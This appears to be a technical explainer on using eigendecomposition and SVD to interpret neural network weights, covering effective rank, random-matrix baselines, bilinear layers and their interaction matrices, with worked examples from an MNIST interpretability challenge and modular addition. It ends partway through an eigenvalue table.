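# Eigendecomposition of neural network weights and the low-rank structure of trained models

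## What are eigenvectors, singular vectors and low rank?

Eigendecomposition rewrites a matrix, a grid of numbers, as a sum of simple terms, each consisting of a direction and a number that gives its strength. Most of what a neural network learns is stored in matrices, so researchers can decompose a trained network in the same way. They do this because a few terms account for most of a matrix in many trained models, and because a person can sometimes tell what a term detects by looking at it, for instance as a picture. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

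### The matrices in a network

A weight matrix W turns a vector (a list of numbers) x into another vector, y = Wx. The entry in row i and column j determines how much input j adds to output i. Training sets these entries, and they don't change afterwards. The vectors that pass through the network, called activations, depend on the input.

A transformer, the design behind current language models, first splits text into a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The embedding matrix assigns each token a vector. A stack of layers then adds to these vectors, one layer after another. Elhage and colleagues call the running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final vector into one score for every possible next token.

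Attention layers alternate with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, each moving information from one token's position to another's. Two products of weight matrices determine a head's behaviour. The QK matrix determines which positions the head reads from, and the OV matrix determines what it copies. An MLP layer works on each position separately. One matrix expands the vector into a hidden layer, typically four times as wide, a nonlinear function acts on each hidden unit or "neuron", and a second matrix shrinks the result back. A matrix decomposition describes only the linear steps before and after the nonlinear function, which makes MLP layers hard to analyse this way. Bilinear layers, which leave that function out, are the main exception and the reason the method has progressed as far as it has.

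### Features

Interpretability researchers want to describe activations in terms of features. They use the term loosely, but it usually means a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in activation space. The projection of the activation vector onto that direction measures how strongly the property is present. Many individual neurons don't correspond to a single feature because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the vision model Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

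The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a popular answer to this. It is a small second network that learns to rebuild each of the first network's activation vectors as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called an SAE feature, and many have a meaning that people can describe. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) describes one setup for a small language model in which the activation vectors had 512 entries, the dictionary had four times as many features, and the SAE could use 30 of them for any one vector. The SAE learned the dictionary from about 150 million tokens of text.

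SAE features are typically combinations of a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that this makes it hard to trace how an MLP layer computes a feature. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAEs provide, which weakens the case against using neurons. SAE features are still a useful vocabulary for what follows, but they shouldn't be treated as the known right answer when judging other methods.

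### Eigenvectors and eigenvalues

Multiplying a vector by a square matrix A usually changes both its length and its direction. An eigenvector v is a vector that A only scales, and the eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor, so Av = λv. A negative eigenvalue also reverses the vector's direction.

Take this matrix:

```
A = ( 2  1 )
    ( 1  2 )
```

The matrix sends the vector (1, 1) to (3, 3), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3. It sends (1, −1) to itself, so (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. It sends (1, 0) to (2, 1), which points in a different direction, so (1, 0) is not an eigenvector.

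The two eigenvectors are perpendicular, and this is no accident of the example. A matrix is symmetric if the entry in row i, column j always equals the entry in row j, column i. The spectral theorem states that every symmetric n × n matrix of real numbers has n mutually perpendicular eigenvectors with real eigenvalues, and that the matrix equals the sum

A = λ₁v₁v₁ᵀ + λ₂v₂v₂ᵀ + … + λₙvₙvₙᵀ,

where each v has length 1 and vvᵀ is the grid of all products of pairs of v's entries. For the example, scaling (1, 1) and (1, −1) to length 1 gives

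```
( 2  1 )  =  3 · ( 0.5  0.5 )  +  1 · (  0.5  -0.5 )
( 1  2 )         ( 0.5  0.5 )         ( -0.5   0.5 )
```

Dropping the weaker term leaves a matrix with 1.5 in every position. The error is the dropped term, whose entries are 0.5 and −0.5. We can measure its size by summing the squares of its entries, which gives 1, or 1². The same sum for the original matrix is 10, or 3² + 1², so the remaining term keeps 90% of the total. Because the terms are perpendicular, the sum of the squared entries always equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues. We can therefore calculate the error from the eigenvalues without computing the new matrix.

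### Why most weight matrices need the SVD

Few weight matrices in a network are symmetric. An MLP layer's first matrix might have 2,048 rows and 512 columns, so its input and output live in different spaces and "the same direction, stretched" has no meaning. Square matrices without symmetry do have eigenvalues, but these can mislead. Consider

```
( 0  1 )
( 0  0 )
```

Its only eigenvalue is 0, which suggests a matrix that does nothing. Yet it sends (0, 1) to (1, 0), at full length.

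The singular value decomposition (SVD) avoids the problem by allowing one direction for the input and another for the output. Any matrix at all equals a sum

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

in which the input directions v are perpendicular to one another, the output directions u are too, and the strengths σ, the singular values, are never negative. Each term takes the part of the input that lies along v, multiplies it by σ and sends it out along u. The matrix above has singular values 1 and 0, which describes it properly. One can find the v's and σ's by eigendecomposition after all: WᵀW is always symmetric, its eigenvectors are the v's, and its eigenvalues are the squares of the σ's. For a symmetric matrix the singular values are simply the eigenvalues without their signs. The sign is worth keeping where it exists, since it separates terms that raise an output from terms that lower it, and for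 that reason eigendecomposition remains the better tool on symmetric matrices.

"Spectrum" is the name for the list of eigenvalues or singular values, ordered by size.

### Rank, truncation and the best approximation

The rank of a matrix is the number of non-zero terms in its SVD. Truncation keeps the k terms with the largest singular values and deletes the rest. The example matrix A has rank 2, and its truncated version, with 1.5 in every entry, has rank 1. Truncation saves storage, since each term of a 2,048 × 512 matrix takes only 2,561 numbers, while the full matrix takes more than a million. Interpretability researchers care more about having fewer terms to examine.

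No matrix of rank k is closer to the original than the truncated one, whether we measure the error by the sum of squared entries or by the largest error on any input of length 1. This result is usually named after Eckart and Young, who published it in *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank* (1936). Stewart (1993), in *On the Early History of the Singular Value Decomposition*, calls that name incorrect because Erhard Schmidt had proved the theorem for integral equations in 1907, and Eckart and Young rediscovered it for rectangular matrices.

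The proof for the worst-case error, which Stewart credits to Hermann Weyl, is short. Let B be any matrix of rank k. Its outputs span only k dimensions, so it must map some nonzero combination of W's k + 1 strongest input directions to zero. When this combination is scaled to length 1, W stretches it by at least σₖ₊₁, the smallest of the k + 1 strengths, so the outputs of W and B differ by at least σₖ₊₁ on this input. Truncation's error on any input of length 1 is at most σₖ₊₁, so no matrix of rank k has a smaller worst-case error.

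The approximation is "best" only under an error measure that gives every matrix entry equal weight, while some entries may matter more to a network's performance. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the weak terms of a real model can be deleted without harm. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the remaining terms mean anything. Eckart and Young faced this problem with matrices of many people's scores on a battery of psychological tests, and asked whether the leading terms were the independent abilities behind the scores. They proposed giving the same tests to a second group of people and checking whether the same test-side directions appeared. Nearly the same question applies to neural networks, and it can be checked in the same way, with a second training run in place of the second group.

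### Effective rank

Trained matrices almost never contain exact zeros in their spectra, so their rank in the strict sense is nearly always full and tells us little. When people call a trained matrix "low-rank" they mean that its spectrum falls off quickly. Effective rank puts a number on this. Pearce and colleagues use

effective rank = (sum of |λ|)² / (sum of λ²).

For the example matrix, this is (3 + 1)² / (9 + 1) = 1.6, which is between the values for one term and for two equal terms. If k eigenvalues have equal size and the rest are zero, the formula gives exactly k. Multiplying the matrix by a nonzero constant doesn't change the result.

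Many tiny eigenvalues can together raise the effective rank considerably, even when they add little to the sum of squares. Suppose a matrix has one eigenvalue of 10 and five hundred of 0.1. The top term alone holds 95% of the sum of squares, yet the effective rank is (10 + 50)² / (100 + 5), or about 34. The matrix therefore looks close to rank one by truncation error but not by effective rank, and both measures are correct. Other formulas are also called "effective rank", so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

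### What noise looks like

A network starts out with random weights, and the spectrum of a random matrix is already sloped, so a slope alone is not evidence of learning. The eigenvalues of a large symmetric matrix of independent random numbers follow a half-circle-shaped curve around zero (the Wigner semicircle), with most of them in the middle and few near the edges. The largest is about two and a half times the typical one in size. By the formula above, such a matrix has an effective rank of about 72% of its width, so a random 512 × 512 matrix has an effective rank of about 370 even though it contains no structure.

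The singular values of a random matrix follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. If the matrix has m rows, n columns and entries with standard deviation s, they lie between s·|√n − √m| and s·(√n + √m). For a 2,048 × 512 matrix, the upper limit is three times the lower one. For a square matrix the lower limit is zero, so a plot of the singular values slopes down to zero, which can be mistaken for low rank. If you delete the weaker half of the terms in a large random square matrix, about 89% of the sum of squares remains, so finding the same percentage in a trained matrix is not, by itself, evidence that training had any effect.

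A baseline is therefore necessary. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compared the weight matrices of three language models, BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B, with the Marchenko–Pastur curve, scaling the curve by each matrix's variance. In all three, the query matrices (one of the two factors of QK) had singular values well above the curve's upper edge. The attention-output matrices, a factor of OV, stayed much closer to the curve, even after full training. Pearce and colleagues similarly compared the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix derived from a language model's weights with those of a random symmetric matrix with the same spread of entries. Two eigenvalues of the weight-derived matrix stood out, at 0.62 and −0.66.

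A matrix can differ from noise without being low-rank. It can have a dozen singular values far above the edge and still have a broad, noise-like bulk beneath them that nobody has shown to be dispensable. The baseline also has to be built the same way as the matrix under study, because the architecture alone can make a matrix low-rank. An attention head usually works in only 64 or 128 dimensions. In a model with a 768-wide residual stream and 64-wide heads, each OV matrix is 768 × 768 but has at least 704 singular values of exactly zero, even before training.

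### Weights or activations

Most interpretability work on language models studies activations. Researchers run the model on a large body of text, record the vectors and look for patterns. SAEs, for example, find features that depend on the text used, so those features don't reflect any behaviour that the text never triggered. Pearce and colleagues add that such methods find which features are present without explaining how the layer's weights produce them.

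Conclusions drawn from a model's weights alone hold for every input. The simplest example is a transformer with no layers, which Elhage and colleagues use as a warm-up. The product of its unembedding and embedding matrices is a table of the model's score for each possible next token after each current token, and this table fully describes what the model does on any text. Real models are far more complicated, but Pearce and colleagues hope that the same property might one day allow proofs about a layer, by bounding how much the terms left out of an explanation could contribute.

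The weakness of a weights-only analysis is that it includes inputs that never occur. If the inputs to the example matrix always lie close to (1, −1), the term with eigenvalue 3 contributes almost nothing and the term with eigenvalue 1 produces nearly all of the output, so truncation deletes the wrong term. Staats and colleagues checked for this mismatch by comparing singular vectors with the directions along which real activations vary most. In the matrices they examined, the two tended to line up where the singular values departed from the noise curve, and hardly at all inside it. This is encouraging, but checking it required activations. Pearce and colleagues also depend on activations when they decompose a layer deep inside a language model, because they first need an output direction to explain, and they take it from an SAE, which is trained on activations.

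## How can a nonlinear layer be written as a matrix and diagonalised?

An ordinary MLP layer is hard to decompose because it applies a nonlinear function σ to each entry of Wx, where W is the layer's first matrix and x is its input. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃), the effect of x₁ depends on x₂ and x₃. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 if x₂ and x₃ are equal, but does nothing if x₃ is larger than x₂ by 1 or more.

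Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, writes any such layer σ(Wx) as m(x) ⊙ Wx, where ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and m(x) is a "modifier vector". For ReLU, m(x) has a one for every active neuron and a zero for every inactive one. If we could work out m(x) from the features in the input, we could explain why the layer produces one output and not another. But the only general formula for m(x) is σ(Wx) divided by Wx, which already requires the layer's output, so the explanation is circular.

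Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, point to a second obstacle. Because σ acts on each neuron separately, the neurons are a privileged set of directions, and we can't swap them for a more convenient set or treat a weighted sum of neurons as one unit. Features are usually weighted sums of neurons, so we can't analyse most of them as single units.

### Dropping the nonlinear function

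A gated linear unit (GLU) is an MLP layer with two input matrices, W and V. It computes (Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx) and multiplies the result by an output matrix P. Leaving out σ gives the bilinear layer:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx), with output y = P g(x).

The modifier vector is now Wx, a linear function of the input x. The layer is still nonlinear because it multiplies the input by itself, so doubling x quadruples the output.

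Sharkey traces layers of this form to Mnih and Hinton (2007) and Dauphin and colleagues (2016), and proposed using them because they are easier to analyse than standard MLPs and perform at least as well. They perform slightly worse than SwiGLU, a widely used GLU. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg built an eigendecomposition method on this proposal, and a larger group including Pearce and Sharkey developed it further.

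The main advantage of a bilinear layer is that features interact only in pairs. Suppose the input is a sum of features, x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where each d is a direction and each a is its strength. Multiplying out (Wx) ⊙ (Vx) gives one contribution for every pair of features, including each feature paired with itself, and the output is the sum of these contributions. If 30 features are active, there are 465 pairs, but we can study each pair separately and add up the results, which is impossible with ReLU.

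Sharkey uses the same expansion to analyse a transformer with one attention layer and one bilinear MLP. The MLP's input is the current token's embedding plus what each attention head has copied from other positions. Every product in the MLP therefore pairs the embedding with itself, the embedding with a head's output, or one head's output with another's.

### From one neuron to an interaction matrix

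Let w and v be one neuron's rows of W and V. The neuron computes

(w·x)(v·x) = xᵀ(wvᵀ)x,

where wvᵀ is the grid of all products wᵢvⱼ. The entry in row i and column j is the weight on the product xᵢxⱼ. The output is quadratic in x but linear in these products, which is why a matrix can describe a nonlinear layer. For w = (1, 2) and v = (3, −1), the neuron computes (x₁ + 2x₂)(3x₁ − x₂), and its matrix is

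```
wvᵀ = ( 3  -1 )
      ( 6  -2 )
```

Stacking these matrices, one per hidden neuron, gives a three-way array called the bilinear tensor, with entries b_aij = w_ai·v_aj for neuron a and inputs i and j. For a layer with 512 inputs and 2,048 hidden neurons, the tensor has more than 500 million entries, although it contains no information beyond what is in W and V.

Nobody wants to look at 2,048 matrices, and a single neuron is rarely the thing we want to explain. We therefore choose an output direction u and ask what determines u·y, the layer's output along it. In a digit classifier, u could be the unembedding vector for the digit 5, so that u·y is the score for 5. Since y = P g(x), the output along u is a weighted sum of the hidden neurons, with weights c = Pᵀu. The same weighted sum of the neurons' matrices gives a single matrix for the output direction:

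M = c₁w₁v₁ᵀ + c₂w₂v₂ᵀ + … = Wᵀ diag(c) V.

Here diag(c) is the matrix with c on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This product takes little compute and doesn't require building the full tensor. Any vector can serve as u, including the difference between two vectors. To see why a classifier scores 5 above 6, we set u to the unembedding vector for 5 minus the one for 6, and decompose the resulting matrix. A difference is often the better choice because a classifier's decision depends only on how its scores compare.

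### Discarding the part that contributes nothing

M is usually not symmetric, so the spectral theorem doesn't apply to it yet. But every square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part:

M = ½(M + Mᵀ) + ½(M − Mᵀ).

Call the second part A. Its transpose is −A. Since xᵀAx is a single number, transposing it changes nothing, so xᵀAx = xᵀAᵀx = −xᵀAx. Only zero equals its own negative, so A contributes nothing to the output for any x. The reason is easy to see in the entries. The product x₁x₂ is the same as x₂x₁, so only the sum of their two weights matters. In the example above the weights are −1 and 6, and we can replace both with their average, 2.5:

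```
Q = ( 3    2.5 )
    ( 2.5  -2  )
```

The symmetric part, Q = ½(M + Mᵀ), is the interaction matrix for the output direction u. (Pearce and colleagues also use the name for a single neuron's matrix.)

Symmetrising also gives each quadratic function exactly one matrix. Many different weights produce the same function. For example, swapping w and v, or doubling w and halving v, leaves the neuron's output unchanged. Q stays the same too, because the function's coefficients determine its entries: the diagonal entries are the coefficients of x₁², x₂² and so on, and each off-diagonal entry is half the coefficient of the corresponding product, such as x₁x₂. The eigenvectors of Q therefore describe what the layer computes along u, regardless of which equivalent weights training produced.

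### The eigenvector activation formula

The spectral theorem now applies, so Q = λ₁v₁v₁ᵀ + λ₂v₂v₂ᵀ + …, where the v's are no longer rows of V but the eigenvectors of Q. Putting x on both sides gives the central formula of the method:

u·y = xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

To compute the output along u, we project the input onto each eigenvector, square the result, multiply by the eigenvalue and add up the resulting terms. Pearce and colleagues call each term the activation of its eigenvector. With all terms included, the formula is exact for every input. Deriving it requires no data, except any used to choose u.

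Because of the square, replacing an eigenvector v with −v doesn't change the output, so the eigenvector's sign is arbitrary. When researchers display an eigenvector as a picture with positive regions in blue and negative regions in red, they could swap the colours. The sign of the eigenvalue is not arbitrary, because it determines whether the eigenvector's term can only raise the output or only lower it.

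An input that matches only the blue regions or only the red regions gives a large activation. An input that matches both gives a small one, because the two contributions to v·x cancel before the squaring. Pearce and colleagues compare this to XOR, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true. For example, the eigenvector (1, −1)/√2 with eigenvalue 2 contributes (x₁ − x₂)². If x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, this is XOR, since it equals 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1). So one eigenvector can respond to two different patterns, and the decomposition doesn't require them to be related.

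In this formula, each eigenvector's contribution does not depend on how strongly the input lies along the others. This makes the terms much easier to study than the raw entries of Q, where every input interacts with every other. The independence holds only for the chosen output direction u. Another output direction has its own interaction matrix and eigenvectors, which generally overlap with the first set.

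### An older use in neuroscience, and a warning

Berkes and Wiskott (2006) had applied the same mathematics to models of the visual system in *On the analysis and interpretation of inhomogeneous quadratic forms as receptive fields*. They analysed simulated cells whose response was a quadratic function of a 16 × 16 image patch. They interpreted the top eigenvector as the patch that, among those with the same contrast energy, most excites the quadratic part of the response, and the bottom eigenvector as the one that most inhibits it.

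In one of their cells, the two leading eigenvectors had almost equal eigenvalues and were patches of stripes at the same angle, a quarter of a cycle apart. As the stripes in an image move sideways, the image's projection onto one eigenvector grows while its projection onto the other shrinks, and the sum of their squares stays about the same. The cell therefore responds to stripes at that angle wherever they fall, as complex cells in the visual cortex do. Neither eigenvector shows this alone. When two eigenvalues are equal, any two perpendicular directions in the plane their eigenvectors span are equally good eigenvectors, so the plane is the meaningful object.

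Even when the eigenvalues are well separated, the same function can be written as a sum of squares in other ways. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), which has eigenvalues 3 and 1, corresponds to 2x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + 2x₂². This also equals 2(x₁ + ½x₂)² + 1.5x₂², whose two directions are not perpendicular. Berkes and Wiskott show that rotating the excitatory filters of an equivalent two-layer network among themselves, or the inhibitory ones among themselves, does not change the output. Eigendecomposition selects one form by requiring perpendicular directions, which is mathematically convenient, but there is no obvious reason to expect a network to meet this requirement.

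The eigendecomposition also depends on the scale of the inputs. If an earlier layer doubles x₁ and this layer halves its weights on x₁, the network computes the same function, but the eigenvectors of Q can change direction.

### The product of two inputs

Consider a neuron that multiplies two inputs, with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), so that its output is x₁x₂. If the inputs are 0 or 1, this is a logical AND. Its raw matrix wvᵀ has a 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere, which makes it the earlier example of a matrix with misleading eigenvalues. Symmetrising fixes this:

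```
Q = (  0   0.5 )
    ( 0.5   0  )
```

Q sends (1, 1) to half of itself and (1, −1) to minus half of itself. The eigenvalues are therefore +½ and −½, with eigenvectors along the sum and the difference of the inputs. Scaling the eigenvectors to length 1 and applying the formula gives

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Positive term | Negative term | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
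| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When only one input is active, it activates both eigenvectors equally and the two terms cancel. When both inputs are active, the negative term vanishes and the positive one remains. An AND-like computation therefore appears in the spectrum as a pair of opposite eigenvalues. We have to read the two eigenvectors together, because with the positive term alone the neuron would seem to respond to either input by itself, though less strongly. The eigenvalues of 0.62 and −0.66 that Pearce and colleagues found in a language model are such a pair, for a feature that activates when a negation such as "not" occurs with negative sentiment.

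Conversely, every pair of eigenvectors with eigenvalues λ and −λ computes a product of two directions. If p and q are the input's projections onto the two eigenvectors, their joint contribution is λ(p² − q²) = λ(p + q)(p − q). It isn't always sensible to call this product an AND. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) describes a difference of two squares as a detector for the first direction and not the second. Both descriptions fit the same matrix, so choosing between them requires some knowledge of the inputs. "AND" is better if real inputs lie along the p + q and p − q directions, and "one but not the other" is better if they lie along the eigenvectors themselves.

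### Does the architecture force low rank?

The x₁x₂ neuron is typical. Alfakih (2016), in *On Yielding and Jointly Yielding Entries of Euclidean Distance Matrices*, proves a general result about matrices of the form abᵀ + baᵀ. Any direction perpendicular to both a and b is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0, so only the plane containing a and b matters, and there the problem reduces to a 2 × 2 matrix. Halving Alfakih's formula gives the eigenvalues of one bilinear neuron's symmetrised matrix:

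λ = ½(w·v ± |w||v|),

where |w| is the length of w. Unless w and v are parallel, one eigenvalue is positive and the other negative. For the earlier neuron, with w = (1, 2) and v = (3, −1), they are about 4.04 and −3.04. If w and v are perpendicular, the eigenvalues are exactly opposite. If the two are parallel, there is only one non-zero eigenvalue, and the neuron just squares a single projection. Two random vectors with 512 entries are nearly perpendicular, so most neurons start training with a nearly opposite pair.

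Each hidden neuron therefore adds at most two to the rank of Q. A layer with only five hidden neurons can't produce an interaction matrix of rank above ten, so finding low rank there would be uninformative. With 512 inputs, 256 neurons are enough for full rank. For example, the interaction matrix of x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + … + x₅₁₁x₅₁₂ has 256 eigenvalues of +½ and 256 of −½. A typical layer of that width has 2,048 hidden neurons, so if its interaction matrices are close to low rank, the number of neurons is not the reason.

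Training a bilinear layer doesn't automatically give it low-rank matrices. Dooms and colleagues trained bilinear autoencoders on a small Qwen 3.5 language model. These are relatives of the SAE in which each feature is a quadratic function of the activations and so has its own symmetric matrix. When every feature could use all the hidden neurons, most of the matrices had full rank. When the researchers allowed only 0.1% of the weights between neurons and features to be non-zero, about five dimensions captured most features well. An autoencoder has a different training objective from an ordinary layer, so these results don't tell us whether the matrices inside a classifier or a language model will have low rank.

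### Biases

A bilinear layer without biases gives the same output for x and −x, and zero when the input is zero. It cannot compute something as simple as x₁ on its own. Adding a constant vector to each side removes the restriction. Multiplying out (Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + c) gives

- an interaction term, (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)
- a linear term, c ⊙ (Wx) + b ⊙ (Vx)
- a constant term, b ⊙ c.

To include biases in the decomposition, we append a 1 to the input, append b to W as an extra column, and append c to V in the same way. The layer then has the bias-free form with one more input, so everything above applies. Each eigenvector gains an extra entry β, and its activation becomes λ(v·x + β)². This term is zero at v·x = −β, so x and −x can now give different outputs.

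The linear function x₁ is the product of x₁ and the constant 1, so the formula for x₁x₂ gives x₁ = ¼(x₁ + 1)² − ¼(x₁ − 1)². A purely linear effect therefore also appears as a pair of opposite eigenvalues. In a layer with biases, checking the extra entry for the constant first helps avoid mistaking such an effect for an AND-like circuit.

Berkes and Wiskott point out that the linear term dominates for small inputs and the quadratic term for large ones, so in general we can't ignore either, though the linear part happened to be very small in their simulated cells. Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models because doing so didn't hurt performance. They also report that models trained with biases often use them poorly and instead learn quadratic patterns that act as a constant.

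### When there is no output direction to start from

So far, someone has had to choose u. Sharkey suggested higher-order SVD for studying the whole tensor, and Pearce and colleagues use a simple version of it to find output directions from the weights. They first multiply P into the bilinear tensor, giving one interaction matrix per output. They then flatten each interaction matrix into a row and stack the rows into a matrix with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs. The SVD of this matrix gives terms ordered by strength. Each term pairs an output direction with a row that we can reshape into an interaction matrix and decompose into eigenvectors as before.

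Pearce and colleagues tried this on a classifier of handwritten digits. The strongest output direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a prominent horizontal one, mainly 5. The second strongest depended on which way the digit's top stroke runs. Weaker directions seemed to pick out particular parts of digits but were harder to describe. The researchers judged the results no easier to interpret than those from decomposing each digit's score separately. They expect the technique to be more useful for models with many outputs, but also to need more computation.

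One weakness of higher-order SVD is that it ranks directions by the size of their weights. A direction that raised all ten digit scores by the same amount would change no prediction, but it would still rank highly if its weights were large.

If we do have a set of output directions, u₁ to uₘ, and they span the output space, their eigenvectors together determine the whole layer. It might seem that we could rebuild the tensor by attaching each interaction matrix Qₖ to its own direction uₖ and adding up. This counts shared parts twice when the directions overlap. The remedy is to attach Qₖ to a corrected direction uₖ⁺, taken from the pseudo-inverse, a generalisation of the matrix inverse to matrices that needn't be square:

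B = u₁⁺ ⊗ Q₁ + u₂⁺ ⊗ Q₂ + … + uₘ⁺ ⊗ Qₘ,

where B is the bilinear tensor with P included, and ⊗ means forming all products of entries. Suppose the output is (y₁, y₂) and the chosen directions are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which read off y₁ and y₁ + y₂. The corrected directions are (1, −1) and (0, 1), and indeed y₁·(1, −1) + (y₁ + y₂)·(0, 1) = (y₁, y₂). Replacing each Qₖ with its own eigendecomposition then expresses the entire layer in terms of eigenvectors, with nothing left over.

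For a layer with 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 hidden neurons, the exact decomposition is more than forty times as large as the original weights. It has 512 eigenvectors for each of the 512 output directions, or 262,144 in all, which together contain about 134 million numbers. The original matrices W, V and P contain about 3 million. The decomposition therefore makes the layer easier to understand only if a small fraction of its terms accounts for most of the layer's output.

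## Does the method recover the algorithm when the answer is known?

A short list of strong eigenvectors is only useful if it describes what the layer computes. This is easiest to check on a task with a known solution. Two such tasks are a puzzle about a hidden image and addition with wrap-around, as on a clock.

### The hidden image

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, published a small convolutional network (a common type of image classifier) and challenged others to work out the rule behind its training labels by examining the network's internals. The rule split MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into two classes of roughly equal size. The network classified 95.58% of test images correctly. Casper wanted a problem that had not been chosen for being easy to interpret.

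Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, solved the challenge by studying a layer of 200 neurons just before the output. They plotted the activations along the two directions of greatest variation, and the points formed a V. Images from one class lay at the corner and images from the other lay along the two arms. For each neuron they then generated an image that activates it strongly. Many of these images looked like a 1 or the negative of a 1. Casper had supplied a picture of a 1 as a hint, so they ran that picture and its negative through the network. The picture landed at the far end of one arm, and the negative lined up with the other arm.

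After some trial and error, they found a formula that agreed with the network on 96.2% of images. They also proposed that 48 neurons detect the 1, 31 detect its negative and 121 do nothing. To test this account, they replaced every neuron's activation with its activation on another image that would be equivalent if the account were right. The network's label stayed the same 93–94% of the time.

The true rule, as Casper, in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, later explained, used the sum of absolute pixel differences between an image and the target 1. Images at a small or a large distance got the label 1, and those at a medium distance got 0. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had instead used the dot product s = x·(t − ½), where x is the image and t the target. The two are nearly the same thing. If a target pixel t is exactly 0 or 1, then |x − t| = x + t − 2xt, and summing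 over pixels gives

distance = (sum of t) − 2s.

MNIST pixels are mostly close to black or white, so the distance is almost a linear function of s. The label therefore depends on whether s falls inside a band, which Heimersheim and Hobbhahn put at −17,305 to −7,762. Being outside that band is the same as

(s + 12,534)² > 4,772²,

which is one squared projection with a bias, compared with a threshold. A bilinear layer with biases can compute this with a single eigenvector and a constant.

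Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear model on this task and decomposed the difference between its two output scores. One eigenvalue was large and positive, and the others were at or close to zero. The leading eigenvector, drawn as an image, shows the target. An image close to the target matches the eigenvector's blue regions, and one close to the target's negative matches its red regions, so both score highly. This eigenvector alone was enough to do the task.

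Two weaker eigenvectors also appeared. They seemed to sharpen the decision boundary around particular training images, and the negative one penalised diagonal shapes. Both disappeared when the researchers regularised the model more strongly, which supports their view that these eigenvectors came from overfitting. The learned bias contributed negatively, so the squared match has to exceed a threshold before the model answers "true". Models without biases did worse here, unlike in most of the researchers' other experiments, because the band in the formula above isn't centred on zero, as a square without a bias term always is.

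This success falls short of solving Casper's challenge, because Pearce and colleagues analysed a new bilinear model that they had trained themselves. They state that their method doesn't work on the original network, which Casper had asked people to explain. The solution was also already public, and the rule happens to suit a bilinear layer almost perfectly. They describe the rule slightly differently too, using cosine similarity, which ignores an image's overall brightness, instead of Casper's distance, which doesn't.

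Reading the target off the weights required no hint, dataset or search through 200 neurons. Casper regretted giving the hint in the original challenge because it let one person find the rule just by playing with the model.

Casper's other challenge was a transformer trained to label pairs of whole numbers by a deliberately irregular rule. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn argued that nobody could feasibly recover the rule from that network, because it had learned to interpolate between nearby training examples. Casper accepted this as a solution. So even when we know the rule behind the labels, we don't always know which algorithm a decomposition should find.

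### Modular addition

Modular addition is a better test because the algorithm itself is known. The task is to add two whole numbers a and b and give the remainder after dividing by p. With p = 113, for example, 100 + 20 gives 7. The network receives each number as a one-hot vector of p entries, all zero except for a 1 at that number's position. Joining the two vectors gives an input x with 2p entries, or 226 for p = 113.

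Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that solve the task in a network whose neurons square their inputs. Each neuron adds a cosine wave in a to a cosine wave in b and squares the result. Gromov also showed that ordinary training finds approximately the same weights. Up to scale, the score for each possible answer c is

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

where the sum runs over the frequencies k that the network uses. A frequency is the number of complete waves that fit into p steps, and for p = 113 there are 56 different ones. When c is the right answer, every cosine equals 1. In exact arithmetic a single frequency would be enough to pick out the right answer, but the runner-up would score only 0.0015 less. Further frequencies widen the gap, since they disagree about which wrong answers are nearly right.

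To find the eigenvalues, take one frequency and one answer c, and define two waves:

uₐ = cos(2πk(a − c/2)/p) and vₐ = sin(2πk(a − c/2)/p).

The addition formula for cosines turns the score into uₐu_b − vₐv_b. These are two products of two inputs, and the identity for x₁x₂ from the previous section rewrites them as squares:

¼(uₐ + u_b)² + ¼(vₐ − v_b)² − ¼(uₐ − u_b)² − ¼(vₐ + v_b)².

Because x is one-hot, uₐ + u_b is simply the dot product of x with the vector (u, u), which lists the wave u twice, once for each number. The other three brackets work the same way. The four vectors are perpendicular to one another, and each has a squared length of p. Scaling them to length 1 therefore multiplies each ¼ by p:

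| Eigenvector (before scaling) | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (u, u) | +p/4 |
| (v, −v) | +p/4 |
| (u, −u) | −p/4 |
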